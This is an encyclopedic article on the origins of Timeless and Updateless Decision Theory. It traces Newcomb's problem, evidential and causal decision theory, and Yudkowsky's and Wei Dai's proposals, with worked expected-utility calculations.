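# Timeless and Updateless Decision Theory: Origins and Use by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

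## Newcomb's problem and the two older decision theories, 1969 to 2008

Timeless Decision Theory (TDT) and Updateless Decision Theory (UDT) are theories of rational choice that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Wei Dai developed in 2009 and 2010, largely on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. According to both, an agent should choose as if it were settling the output of its own decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that studied how artificial agents should make decisions, later published versions of both theories. They grew out of a dispute among philosophers that began in 1969 with a puzzle about two boxes. By 2008 the dispute had produced two main accounts of rational choice, each with well-known cases in which it seems to go wrong.

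### Expected utility

Decision theory ranks the acts open to an agent by their expected utility. Utility is a number for how much the agent wants an outcome, and an act's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Choosing the right probabilities takes care. Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a student who reasons that, whether she passes or fails, she will have had more fun if she did not study. She forgets that studying changes her chance of passing. Suppose passing has a utility of 1 if she studied and 5 if she did not, and failing has a utility of −8 if she studied and −2 if she did not. If she gives herself a 90% chance of passing with study and 20% without, the expected utility of studying is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and that of not studying is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should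 study.

So the probability of a state of the world has to depend on the act, and the dispute is over the kind of dependence. Evidential decision theory (EDT), which goes back to Richard Jeffrey's work of 1965, uses ordinary conditional probability:

EU(A) = Σ P(S | A) × U(A, S)

Here A is an act, S runs over the possible states of the world, and U(A, S) is the utility of doing A in state S. P(S | A) is the probability of S given the news that one does A, which is P(S and A) divided by P(A). Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what the act brings about:

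EU(A) = Σ P(S | do(A)) × U(A, S)

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation do(A) for an intervention on A. In a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects, one sets A directly, erases the arrows that lead into A, and lets the change spread only to A's effects.

CDT is older than that notation. Robert Stalnaker sketched it in a 1972 letter, using the probability of the conditional "if I were to do A, S would hold", and Gibbard and Harper developed and published the idea in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978). Other formulations followed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, they give equivalent advice wherever their background assumptions hold. EDT and CDT also agree in the student's case, because the only reason her studying is evidence that she will pass is that it helps cause her to pass. Below, dollars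 stand for utility, so $2,000 is exactly twice as good as $1,000.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised a case in which the two formulas give different answers, and Nozick (1969) introduced it to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. A predictor with a superb record of foreseeing people's choices offers you two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000, and the other is opaque. You may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. The predictor has already made its prediction and left. If it expected you to take only the opaque box, it put $1,000,000 inside; if it expected you to take both, it left that box empty.

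| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose that the predictor is right 90% of the time, whichever way people choose. An EDT agent treats its own choice as news about the box:

- One box: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000
- Both boxes: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

An EDT agent takes only the opaque box, which has a much higher expected value by its calculation. A CDT agent reasons that its choice cannot change what is in the boxes. If q is its probability that the opaque box is full, taking one box is worth q × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more for every value of q, so the agent does so without needing to know how accurate the predictor is.

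EDT's verdict does depend on the predictor's accuracy, though surprisingly little. Call the accuracy p. The agent is indifferent when

p × $1,000,000 = (1 − p) × $1,001,000 + p × $1,000

which gives 2,000,000p = 1,001,000, or p = 50.05%. Anything better than that, barely above a coin toss, and EDT favours one box. The puzzle therefore does not need a godlike being. A fair judge of character would do.

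One-boxers point to the results: most people who took one box are millionaires, and most who took both are not. Two-boxers answer with an argument that goes back to Nozick. Suppose a friend who wants you to do well can see into the opaque box. Whether she sees a million or nothing, she would tell you to take both, and since you know what her advice would be, you may as well follow it without her. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares the millionaires to passengers in business class, who are richer than those in economy, but not because they fly business class. It also sets an exercise, based on a point Brian Skyrms made in 1982, that should trouble one-boxers. If the predictor threatens to show you what is in the box unless you pay $100,000, EDT tells you to pay. An EDT agent that has seen inside will take both boxes whatever it saw, so it treats the fact that it will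 look as a sign that the box is empty.

Philosophers still disagree about whether to take one box or both. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, cited in the Wikipedia article *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0% chose both boxes and 31.2% chose one.

### The chewing-gum case

If Newcomb's problem were the only test, the size of the winnings might seem reason enough to accept EDT. Philosophers who reject it usually reach for a medical example. The literature calls this kind of case Solomon's problem, after a version in which King Solomon wonders whether to send for another man's wife. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, uses chewing gum, because the common version, with a gene that causes both smoking and cancer, runs against what readers know about real cigarettes. A gene called CGTA makes people prone to fatal throat abscesses and also inclines them to chew gum. Chewing gum in fact protects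 the throat. The death rates are these:

| | Chews gum | Does not chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Has the gene | 89% | 99% |
| Lacks the gene | 8% | 11% |

Chewing is the better act in either row of the table. The overall comparison also depends on what share of chewers and non-chewers carry the gene, which the table doesn't show. If, for illustration, 90% of chewers and 10% of non-chewers carry it, then 0.9 × 89% + 0.1 × 8% = 80.9% of chewers die of abscesses, against 0.1 × 99% + 0.9 × 11% = 19.8% of non-chewers. Chewers then die more often overall, the reverse of the comparison within each row. With carriers still at 10% of non-chewers, this reversal happens whenever more than about 15% of chewers carry the gene.

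If survival is worth $1,000,000 and nothing else matters, an EDT agent that knows only these figures values chewing at $191,000 and abstaining at $802,000. So it abstains, giving up real protection to avoid bad news about its genes. A CDT agent uses the same probability of having the gene for both acts. If it sets that probability at one half, it values chewing at $515,000 and abstaining at $450,000, so it chews, which looks plainly right here.

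One defence of EDT, which philosophers call the tickle defence, applies if the gene works by producing a craving. An agent who notices the craving already has evidence that it carries the gene, and chewing gum adds no more, so EDT would recommend the gum. But the defence needs an agent who can observe the relevant cause in itself, and not every agent can. Yudkowsky also points out that the defence's proponents believe the same reasoning leads to taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so it corrects EDT's answer in the medical case but loses the million.

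In both Newcomb's problem and the gum case, a background fact is already fixed, and one act is better whatever that fact is. Nozick, who favoured taking both boxes but without much confidence, had asked one-boxers why it is right to ignore this when choosing boxes but wrong when deciding about the gum. Gibbard and Harper thought the two problems had the same structure, with no difference that would justify treating them differently.

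### Death in Damascus

CDT also has an awkward case, which its own advocates Gibbard and Harper supplied. They retell an old story that Somerset Maugham had used in a 1933 play. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and says he will come for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day and explains that he was surprised because he knew their appointment was in Aleppo. To turn this into a decision problem, Gibbard and Harper add that Death works from an appointment book, compiled weeks ahead from highly reliable predictions, and that a person dies if and only if the book names the city where he will be. The man knows all this, and knows that the book has an entry for him tomorrow. He must decide whether to stay in Damascus or go to Aleppo.

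Let survival be worth $1,000,000 and death nothing, and let d be the man's probability that the book lists Damascus. Under CDT, going to Aleppo is worth d × $1,000,000 and staying is worth (1 − d) × $1,000,000. If he starts at d = 0.7, going is worth $700,000 and staying $300,000, so he decides to go. But that decision is evidence about what the book lists. If the book's predictions are right 90% of the time, he must lower d to 0.1 once he is sure he will go, which makes staying worth $900,000 and going $100,000. He then decides to stay, d rises to 0.9, and going looks better again. Each time, CDT's advice stops being good once he expects to follow it. This doesn't happen in Newcomb's problem, because a CDT agent that becomes sure it will take both boxes still finds taking both $1,000 better.

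Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, argues that this is not a defect in CDT. A rational choice should rest on everything the agent believes at the time, including what he has learned from his own deliberation so far. If the man keeps revising his beliefs in small enough steps, he ends at an even chance of going and staying, where the two acts are worth the same and he just has to pick one. This account is consistent, but it has him value each act at $500,000, as if he had an even chance of living. Schwarz's note *Dicing with death* brings out that his real chance depends on whether Death can predict what breaks the tie. If Death can, and is as reliable about that as about everything else, the man's chance of living is 10%. A coin that Death cannot predict would really give him an even chance, but the story can easily be changed so that Death punishes coin-tossers.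 MIRI's writers built their own variants of the case after 2014.

EDT finds the problem trivial. Either city is worth $100,000, and the price of a camel decides it.

Andy Egan's 2007 counterexample to CDT also depends on instability. Mary wants to shoot her rival and is a good shot, but most people who shoot have a brain lesion that spoils their aim. CDT recommends shooting as long as she thinks she is unlikely to shoot, which Egan found absurd. Armendt replies that CDT stops recommending it once Mary treats her inclination to shoot as evidence of the lesion, and that Egan judged CDT by advice based on beliefs she no longer has. Egan concluded that both standard theories fail and hoped for a third.

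### Precommitment and reflective consistency

Nozick's question about what separates the boxes from the gum has an answer that a causal decision theorist can accept. It comes from considering what the agent would do if it could precommit, that is, bind itself in advance to an act it would otherwise not choose when the time came.

A CDT agent that learns of Newcomb's problem the day before the predictor studies it would want to bind itself to take one box. Binding itself would cause the predictor to fill that box nine times in ten, for an expected $900,000. If it stays free, it knows it will take both boxes and expects only $101,000, so it would pay up to $799,000 to bind itself. The same agent would refuse to pledge to give up gum, because the pledge would not change its genes and would remove the protection that gum provides. Yudkowsky concludes that the two problems differ in structure.

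EDT fails a similar test in Newcomb's Soda, a case from the same paper. Subjects in a trial drink one of two sodas, assigned at random. One soda gives them an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and the other gives them a desire for vanilla. Everyone who drank the chocolate soda gets $1,000,000, and anyone who eats vanilla ice cream gets $1,000. Of those who eat each flavour, 90% drank the matching soda. When choosing an ice cream, an EDT agent values chocolate at $900,000 and vanilla at $101,000, the same figures as in Newcomb's problem, and eats chocolate. Before the soda is poured, the same agent would rather commit to vanilla, which has an expected value of $501,000, against $500,000 for chocolate.

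A causal decision theorist can deny that wanting to bind yourself shows a flaw in the way you decide. Resolving early to take one box causes the million to be there and resolving late does not, so these are different acts with different effects, and there is no change of mind to explain. Yudkowsky objects that the payoff is the same whenever the agent makes the decision, but he admits that this comes close to restating the disagreement. His stronger argument uses reflective consistency. An agent is reflectively consistent if, given the chance, it would not replace its own way of deciding. A CDT agent that expects to meet the predictor and can rewrite its own rule could add the clause "in Newcomb's problem, take only the opaque box". By the agent's own causal reasoning, the amended rule has better consequences, so the agent adopts it. It has to do so before the prediction, because an agent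 that first hears of the problem with the boxes already in front of it sees no gain in the amendment for the choice at hand.

This is hard to dispute as a description of CDT, but it is less clear that it counts against CDT. Yudkowsky himself gives an example that shows why. Suppose a superintelligence will kill your daughter unless you choose between two boxes by alphabetical order, without considering the consequences. Any sensible agent that could rewrite itself to choose that way would do so, but alphabetical order would still be a foolish way to decide. Gibbard and Harper had made much the same point about Newcomb's problem, that a predictor who richly rewards irrationality will make irrational people rich. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a middle position, on which it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box but irrational to take one box. This position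 is coherent, but it means that the disposition is rational under CDT while every act it produces is irrational. With TDT, Yudkowsky tried to avoid this split.

### Forerunners

Others had already tried to close the gap between the best disposition and the best act. The computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter discussed the prisoner's dilemma in his *Scientific American* columns, collected in *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter, 1985). In this game, each of two players does better by defecting no matter what the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Hofstadter proposed that "superrational" players should cooperate because they know that they reason alike. In the Alignment Forum's entry on superrationality, Demski describes it as reasoning as if one controlled the other player's policy in a symmetric game, and adds that Hofstadter never published a full theory.

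The philosopher David Gauthier approached the problem through promises. *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) adapts an example from Hume in which your neighbour will help with your harvest next week only if you sincerely assure him that you will help with his a week later, when you will have nothing to gain from doing so. Gauthier proposed judging whole courses of action. You cannot sincerely assure your neighbour of your help while planning not to give it, so the best plan open to you is to give the assurance and keep it. On his view, that is reason enough to help when the time comes. Parfit (2001) objected that, by this reasoning, a person whose habit of ignoring threats once saved his life would have to go on ignoring them even when doing so now means death.

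Of the earlier works, Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006) came closest to timeless and updateless decision theory. Drescher argued that choices are real even in a deterministic world, and that an agent may sensibly act for the sake of something its act does not cause. He called this link a subjunctive means-end relation. In Newcomb's problem, taking one box is a means to the million dollars in this sense, even though the predictor has already filled the box or left it empty.

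## Yudkowsky's Timeless Decision Theory, from 2009

Yudkowsky had hinted at a "timeless" decision theory on LessWrong before he explained it. He posted a summary, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, in August 2009, after Dai complained that readers had spent a lot of time guessing what the theory was. In his one-sentence summary, you should choose as if you controlled the result of the abstract computation that you are running, and with it the result of every other copy or simulation of that computation. His 2010 paper is more than a hundred pages long. Yudkowsky argues in the first half that a new decision theory is needed, and develops one in the second half by making two changes to Pearl's causal diagrams.

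### Two calculators

One change concerns arithmetic. Suppose a calculator in Mongolia and another on Neptune are each about to multiply 678 by 987 and display the result at the same moment, so that no signal can pass between them. You have inspected both, transistor by transistor, and know they work. You haven't done the multiplication, but a reliable source tells you that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, and you consider them equally likely. What is the chance that both displays will show 669,186?

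The probability is obviously 50%, but an ordinary causal diagram gives 25%. In such a diagram, two events that do not affect each other can be correlated only through a common cause. Once you know everything about that cause, learning about one event gives you no more information about the other. The calculators may come from the same factory, but you already know the physical state they were in when they left it. The diagram therefore treats the displays as independent and multiplies 50% by 50% to get 25%.

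That mistake would make you turn down a certain profit. Suppose someone offers you a ticket for $2 that pays $2.10 if Mongolia shows 669,186 or Neptune shows 669,168. One of the two must happen, so buying the ticket is certain to gain you ten cents. If you believed the diagram, you would give the ticket a 75% chance of paying, value it at about $1.58, and not buy it.

The product follows from things you already know, but you haven't worked it out. This is logical uncertainty, since you aren't missing any physical fact. Some statisticians would object that the product is a fixed number and has no probability. Yudkowsky answers that anyone who has to act on a guess about it needs a number for how strongly to believe each answer, and that this number is all an expected utility calculation needs from a probability.

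Yudkowsky fixes this by adding a node for the unknown product, with arrows to both displays. The node behaves like a hidden cause, so if you see one display, you can infer the product and from it the other display. This also works when the machines can make mistakes. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, he imagines three slightly unreliable calculators computing 123 × 456. If two show 56,088 and one shows 56,086, you believe the two that agree. The node represents your ignorance of the product, which follows the same rules as ignorance about a cause, though Yudkowsky does not think the number physically causes the displays.

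### The decision as a computation

The other change is to treat the agent's own decision as the unknown result of a computation. Yudkowsky introduces Andy, whose mind runs on a computer and can be copied exactly. At seven in the morning the predictor copies Andy, puts the copy through Newcomb's problem, and fills the opaque box if the copy takes only that box. At eight Andy makes his own choice, which can't affect what is in the box. But Andy and his copy are like the two calculators. Someone who knew Andy's complete state at seven, but had not worked out what he would decide, would still expect the two choices to match. The diagram therefore needs a node for the result of Andy's deliberation, with arrows to the copy's choice and to his own.

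A causal decision theorist watching from outside would also expect the match, and would bet on a full box after seeing Andy take only one. But when the theorist has to choose, CDT cuts the act off from whatever led to it, so the theorist imagines taking one box while the predictor's copy takes two. Yudkowsky compares this to imagining that 678 × 987 has one value in Mongolia and another on Neptune. A TDT agent instead intervenes on the result of the computation and lets the change spread to everything that depends on it.

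Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory*, a 2018 critique of MIRI's later theory, rejects this description of CDT. Schwarz says that when causal theorists consider taking one box, they consider a situation in which their decision procedure also recommends one box. This answer is good if the predictor is a shrewd judge of character, who might have misjudged you. It is harder to defend if the predictor has run an exact copy, because an empty box would then mean that the copy chose differently.

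TDT still requires the agent to consider impossible situations. A fixed computation has only one result, so every option the agent does not choose was logically impossible all along. Yudkowsky concedes this but argues that a deliberating agent does not yet know which options are impossible, whereas the causal theorist can already see the contradiction. How to reason about such impossibilities became a main concern of MIRI's later work.

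In the notation of *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, lightly tidied, the agent picks the A in Actions that maximises

Σ Utility(O) × P(this computation yields A □→ O | rest of universe)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes O, and Utility(O) is how much the agent wants each one. P is the agent's probability, taken from a diagram that includes nodes for unknown results. The arrow □→ means "if this were so, that would follow", so the agent sets the node on its left to A and works out how likely O becomes. CDT has do(A) in this place, which is an intervention on the act. "This computation" refers to the computation now evaluating the formula, and Yudkowsky would construct this self-reference with a technique from Gödel. The evaluation doesn't loop forever, because the agent supposes a result instead of running the computation again to find one.

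The last term, "rest of universe", covers what the agent knows about everything else, including the starting state of its own computation. Genes and upbringing may have determined which computation the agent runs, but once the agent takes that computation as given, they provide no further information about its result.

### Newcomb's problem, the gum and the prisoner's dilemma

In Newcomb's problem with an exact copy, setting the result to "one box" makes the copy take one box too, so the predictor fills the opaque box and the agent gets $1,000,000. Setting the result to "both" gives the agent $1,000. If the predictor is right only 90% of the time, the expected payoffs are $900,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking both, the same as under EDT.

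TDT disagrees with EDT about the chewing gum problem. The problem has no predictor, so Yudkowsky asks how the correlation between gum and the gene could have arisen. It could not last among causal decision theorists, because they would all chew once they read the study, and chewing would no longer be evidence of the gene. He supposes instead that people without the gene reason by EDT and avoid gum, while carriers reason in some other way and chew. The gene then determines which computation a person runs, but not what either computation outputs. An agent that sets its own output to "don't chew" is exactly as likely to carry the gene as before, and it loses the gum's protection. A TDT agent therefore chews, as a CDT agent would. On this account, EDT errs by imagining that it abstains while every other carrier who reasons the same way keeps chewing.

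Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and that if only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the cooperator gets 0. A CDT agent defects, since it gets 1 more by defecting whatever the other player does. A TDT agent facing an exact copy of itself compares the 5 from mutual cooperation with the 1 from mutual defection, and cooperates. Hofstadter's superrationality gives the same answer, which TDT derives from a causal diagram.

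Yudkowsky announces the result in his abstract. Altair (2023), in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, a report written at MIRI in 2013 and posted as a preprint ten years later, derives it and also allows for opponents who may not be copies. Suppose the opponent runs the agent's own computation with probability r, and otherwise cooperates with some fixed probability c. With the payoffs above:

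- Cooperate: 5r + 5(1 − r)c
- Defect: r + (1 − r)(5c + 1)

The difference is 5r − 1, which doesn't depend on c, so TDT cooperates whenever r is above 20%. Against an opponent who will cooperate no matter what, r is zero and TDT defects.

### Decision-determined problems

Yudkowsky wants to claim that TDT does as well as any agent could. No theory can do that on every problem, because a problem can reward a way of thinking as such, as his alphabetical-order example showed. He therefore restricts the claim to decision-determined problems, in which the payoff depends on nothing about the agent except the type of choice it makes. The set-up may involve chance, and it may respond to the agent's choice before the agent has made it, as the predictor does, but it may not respond to the agent's genes, name or method of reasoning. The gum case doesn't qualify because its payoff depends on a gene. Newcomb's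 problem qualifies only if it is changed, because a footnote in Nozick's original has the predictor leave the box empty for anyone it expects to decide by tossing a coin, which makes the payoff depend on the agent's method.

No decision theory does better than CDT in a narrower class of problems, where the payoff depends only on acts the agent has already performed. Yudkowsky constructs an agent called Gloria for the wider class. She knows the average payoff of each type of choice and picks the type with the highest. No agent can systematically do better than Gloria, because all agents who make the same type of choice have the same average payoff.

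This is true almost by definition, and at this stage Yudkowsky doesn't claim that Gloria is rational. TDT is supposed to reach the same choices as Gloria by a general method that also works for agents who know less than she does. The optimality claim is therefore hard to dispute, but it persuades only someone who already accepts that decision-determined problems are the right test.

Yudkowsky's best reason for accepting timeless decision theory is a case from Parfit. You are stranded in a desert with no cash, and you cannot lie convincingly. A driver could take you home at a cost of $20 in food and petrol, but will do so only if he expects you to pay him $100 afterwards. If you are a purely selfish CDT agent, you would not pay once safely home. The driver can tell, so he drives off. He only wants the money and has no opinion about rationality. Real people can judge one another's intentions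 a little, and Yudkowsky argues that even a very slight influence of this kind, 0.0001 in his example, makes CDT's expected utilities slightly wrong.

### Does winning show rationality?

CDT's defenders admit that one-boxers get rich but deny that this proves anything. Gibbard and Harper replied that the predictor rewards irrationality. In a 1999 book that Yudkowsky quotes at length, James Joyce has a character called Rachel defend her choice to take the $1,000. Rachel admits that she would like to have been the type who refuses it, like her friend Irene. But she says she envies Irene's options without endorsing Irene's choice, since $1,000 was the most that someone of Rachel's type could get.

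Yudkowsky answers that this predictor does not penalize Rachel's way of thinking. It puts a million dollars in the box for anyone it expects to take only that box, whether they choose by EDT, by alphabetical order or on a whim. Rachel speaks of her type as if it were a gene, but her type consists only of what she chooses.

He has another argument that doesn't depend on which agents end up rich. Suppose that in 10% of rounds the predictor waits and fills the box after seeing the agent's choice. A CDT agent that doesn't know which kind of round it is in will take one box, since a 10% chance of causing a million is worth far more than $1,000. Before any prediction is made, a friend offers to tell the agent which kind of round is coming. In 90% of rounds, the agent would learn that the predictor moves first, take both boxes and get $1,000. If the predictor never errs, the agent expects $1,000,000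 if it stays ignorant and $100,900 if it listens, so it would pay up to $899,100 not to be told, even though the information is true and relevant.

Yudkowsky considers this a terrible sign in a decision theory. EDT has a similar problem, as Skyrms's example showed. But the problem may be less serious than Yudkowsky thinks. Ignorance is often an advantage when you deal with people who can tell what you know, and nobody considers that a flaw in decision theory.

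Schwarz asks what "doing better" means. If two people each face two transparent boxes, both full, the one who takes both leaves with $1,000 more than the one who takes only the million. Over a whole life in a world full of predictors, the one-boxer probably does better. But a world could also contain someone who punishes people for using the one-boxer's theory, and dismissing that world as unfair requires a standard of fairness. The paper Schwarz was reviewing uses a standard close to decision-determination, which requires that the outcome depend only on how the agent does or would behave in the problem. A causal theorist can answer that Newcomb's problem fails this test, because the payoff also depends on what is in the box, which the agent cannot control. Schwarz finds no neutral way to choose between these readings.

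He thinks that even a real lifetime advantage would not make the individual acts correct. It would help an engineer decide what kind of agent to build, but the engineer could get the same benefit in other ways. For example, a CDT agent will cooperate with its twin if it cares about the twin, and will refuse to pay a blackmailer if it has enough pride.

The transparent boxes come from Gibbard and Harper, who thought it absurd to leave behind a thousand dollars you can see when you already have the million beside it. Yudkowsky accepts that any reflectively consistent agent would leave the thousand. He says this seems absurd because of the theory you already hold. He compares the causal theorist to Abby, whose brain has a bug that makes her choose the alphabetically first option whenever she has exactly four. Any other choice seems senseless to her, and she can discover the fault only by asking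 which rule would make her better off.

The comparison is good up to a point, but Abby loses money by the choice she is making, while a two-boxer who can see the million does not. The two sides disagree about whether to judge the rule or the choice, and Abby's case can't settle that. Yudkowsky's considered claim is only that CDT is reflectively inconsistent on such problems, not that he has shown it to be irrational.

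### The missing algorithm

The 2010 paper never gives TDT as a formal algorithm. Yudkowsky postpones it because he wants to add steps related to Jeffrey's idea of ratifiability (roughly, that a choice should still look best once you know you have made it), but the paper does not include them. He also does not say how to assign probabilities to the unknown results of computations, writing that "ask a human mathematician" will do for now.

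Yudkowsky has more difficulty modeling imperfect predictors. A predictor can work out your decision without running a copy of you, much as the young Gauss found that the numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5,050 without adding them one by one. If the predictor's method provably gives the same answer as your own deliberation, a single node in the causal diagram can represent both. If the method is merely reliable, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from your computation to the prediction and attaches an error rate. He calls this reasoning "somewhat ad-hoc", since causal diagrams were not designed to represent relations between mathematical facts. The $900,000 that TDT assigns to taking one box with a 90% accurate predictor depends on that arrow, as does any application of TDT to people, who guess at each other's decisions without running copies of each other.

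Altair supplies a compact statement of the theory. EDT, CDT and TDT all choose the act a with the highest value of

Σ U(o | a) × P(o | a)

where o runs over the outcomes. They differ only in what they do to the diagram before reading P(o | a) from it. EDT leaves the diagram alone. CDT cuts the arrows that lead into the physical act. TDT first collects the nodes that are results of the same calculation and gives each group a common parent, which stands for the abstract result. It then treats the parent of its own act as the thing it is choosing, and cuts any arrows into that. Put this way, TDT is CDT with a better diagram.

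Everything then depends on the diagram, and the formal version gives no more guidance on drawing it than the original did. Somebody has to decide which parts of the world are running the same calculation, and how strongly to link those that are only similar. Altair says this is "not yet an algorithmic process". Two programs might reach the same decision through different code, or one might reason about the other without simulating it. Altair mentions a partial solution that Vladimir Slepnev described in 2010, in which a program cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will. Two such programs cooperate even if their code differs. But each would also cooperate with an opponent that always cooperates, while a TDT agent would defect and take the payoff of 6.

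### Dai's program-submission game

In a comment on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Dai posted a case in which TDT loses to CDT. Omega, LessWrong's usual name for the predictor, hosts a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used above. Omega's players are programs that run TDT and cannot modify themselves. You write and submit one more program, and Omega's programs can read its source code. Each TDT program has an even chance of facing your program or another TDT program, and does not know which.

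If you submit a program that runs CDT, it will defect, and Omega's programs can predict this. Each of them calculates that if it cooperates, any TDT opponent will too, for an expected payoff of ½ × 5 + ½ × 0 = 2.5. If it defects, both kinds of opponent defect, and it gets 1. So it cooperates, as the 20% threshold implies, and your program defects against it and gets 6. If you submit a program that runs TDT, all the programs cooperate and yours gets 5.

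You should therefore submit CDT, and a TDT agent in your place would agree. Now suppose the TDT agent has to play in person and can rewrite itself beforehand. Omega's programs cannot rewrite themselves, so the agent can change itself without this implying that they change too. If the stakes are high enough, it will turn itself into something that defects. Dai concluded that TDT is not reflectively consistent, the same criticism Yudkowsky had made of CDT.

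Yudkowsky replied that the game falls outside the class of problems for which he had made his claim. Omega's programs respond to how your choice depends on theirs, not just to whether you cooperate, so a CDT player and a TDT player face different payoffs for the same act. That is correct, and it saves the claim as he had stated it. But causal theorists defend their theory against Newcomb's problem in much the same way, by saying that it works on the problems it was made for. Yudkowsky also wanted self-modifying AI to use his theory, and such an AI could plausibly face programs that read each other's code.

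He also questioned whether Omega's programs would behave as Dai assumed. They might defect against everyone whenever you submit a CDT program, to deter you from submitting one. Your CDT program would then earn 1, and you would do better to submit TDT and earn 5. But carrying out the threat would also cut each of Omega's programs from an expected 2.5 to 1, so the threat benefits them only if you foresee it and submit TDT instead. You might also submit CDT anyway, expecting them to back down. Yudkowsky had no account of which side gets to commit first when both reason about each other in advance, and he listed this as an open problem.

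## Counterfactual mugging and Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory, from 2009

TDT also loses money in a much simpler problem with no other players, which Vladimir Nesov posted on LessWrong in March 2009 as *Counterfactual Mugging*. The predictor tells you that it tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, the predictor would have paid you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would hand over the $100 after tails. You know all this is true. You hadn't heard of the game before the toss, so you had no chance to precommit, and you will never meet the predictor again.

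Before the toss, being someone who pays looks like an excellent bet:

½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950

Someone who would refuse to pay gets nothing whichever way the coin lands. Once it has landed tails, paying costs $100 and gains nothing. Nesov also supposes that the coin is deterministic, so there is no parallel world in which it landed heads and another version of you collected the money.

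Nesov's case had predecessors. A commenter on his post pointed out that the philosopher Kenny Easwaran had described a version by Von Korff in 2007. Drescher's book contains a similar problem, in which the predictor fills a transparent box only for people who would take only that box whether it looked full or empty.

Another commenter offered a more everyday version. While you are out, a company comes to your house with the last two $100 tickets for a $10,000 prize. Your neighbour buys one for you, it loses, and he asks for his $100 back. The commenters who answered said they would pay him, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. This case differs from counterfactual mugging because you will see your neighbour again, and because he would presumably have given you a winning ticket without first working out whether you would have repaid him for a losing one.

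An agent using CDT, EDT or TDT refuses to pay the predictor because it weighs outcomes by its current beliefs, and it now believes that the coin landed tails. In TDT, setting the output of the agent's computation to "pay" does change the prediction. But the prediction affects the agent's winnings only if the coin landed heads, which the agent gives a probability of zero, so paying is worth −$100 and refusing $0. Discussing a version with larger sums in July 2009, Yudkowsky wrote that paying was obviously the only reflectively consistent answer, since an agent that expected many such offers would rewrite itself to pay, but that he had no general theory that gave this answer.

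### World programs

Dai's solution was to leave out the updating. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, posted in August 2009, he asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, S, which has access to its own source code. S receives an input X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y. Dai asks what follows mathematically if S returns Y on input X. Any program that runs S on X as a subroutine will get Y back, and so will any program that runs a different but logically equivalent subroutine. A predictor's model of the agent can be such a subroutine.

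Dai treats the physical world as a program of this kind. The agent doesn't know which program its world is, so it has a list of candidates and preferences about how each of them runs. For each output it could give, it estimates how all the programs on the list would run, and it picks the output with the highest expected utility. McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives a formal statement of this rule, UDT1. In slightly simplified notation it is

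EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

E runs over the possible combinations of histories, one for each program on the list, and U(E) is how much the agent wants that combination. M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the programs would run that way if the algorithm returned Y on input X.

X appears in the formula only to identify which output the agent is choosing. The agent does not use X as evidence about which world it is in, so worlds where it would never have received X keep their original weight in the sum. LessWrong's wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory* describes the result as an agent that behaves as if it had made every commitment it would have liked to make, without having to think of them all beforehand.

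To apply this to the mugging, Dai writes a short program that gives the agent $100 to start with and runs once for each side of the coin. Dai's predictor asks for money after heads, but with Nesov's labels the agent's final balances are:

| | Tails | Heads | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would pay after tails | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Would refuse after tails | $100 | $100 | $100 |

The agent has seen tails, but it still gives the heads column a weight of one half, so it pays. Paying averages $4,950 more than refusing, as Nesov calculated. The predictor doesn't have to be perfect. If it is right with probability p about both payers and refusers, paying averages $50 + $5,000p and refusing averages $5,100 − $5,000p, so paying is better whenever p is above 50.5%.

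UDT1 needs no causal diagram, but M has to fill the diagram's role in TDT. Dai assigns that role to a "mathematical intuition" whose workings he doesn't specify, and he describes logical uncertainty as an open problem. He also has no method for translating preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs. He nevertheless suggests that the list should by default include every mathematical structure, in case the physicist Max Tegmark is right that all of them physically exist. That would require solving both problems in their most general form.

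### Learning without updating

Dai uses an example to show that an agent that never updates can still learn. An urn holds five red balls and five white ones, and before each draw the agent states the probability that the next ball will be red. Its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that came up. If the first ball is red, ordinary Bayesian reasoning gives 4/9 for another red, since four of the nine remaining balls are red.

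A UDT1 agent keeps every possible order of the balls in its calculation, including the half that begin with white. Its answer after seeing one red ball doesn't affect its score in that half, because the first ball it sees there is white. In the orders that begin with red, the next ball is red 4/9 of the time, and the answer with the best average score is 4/9.

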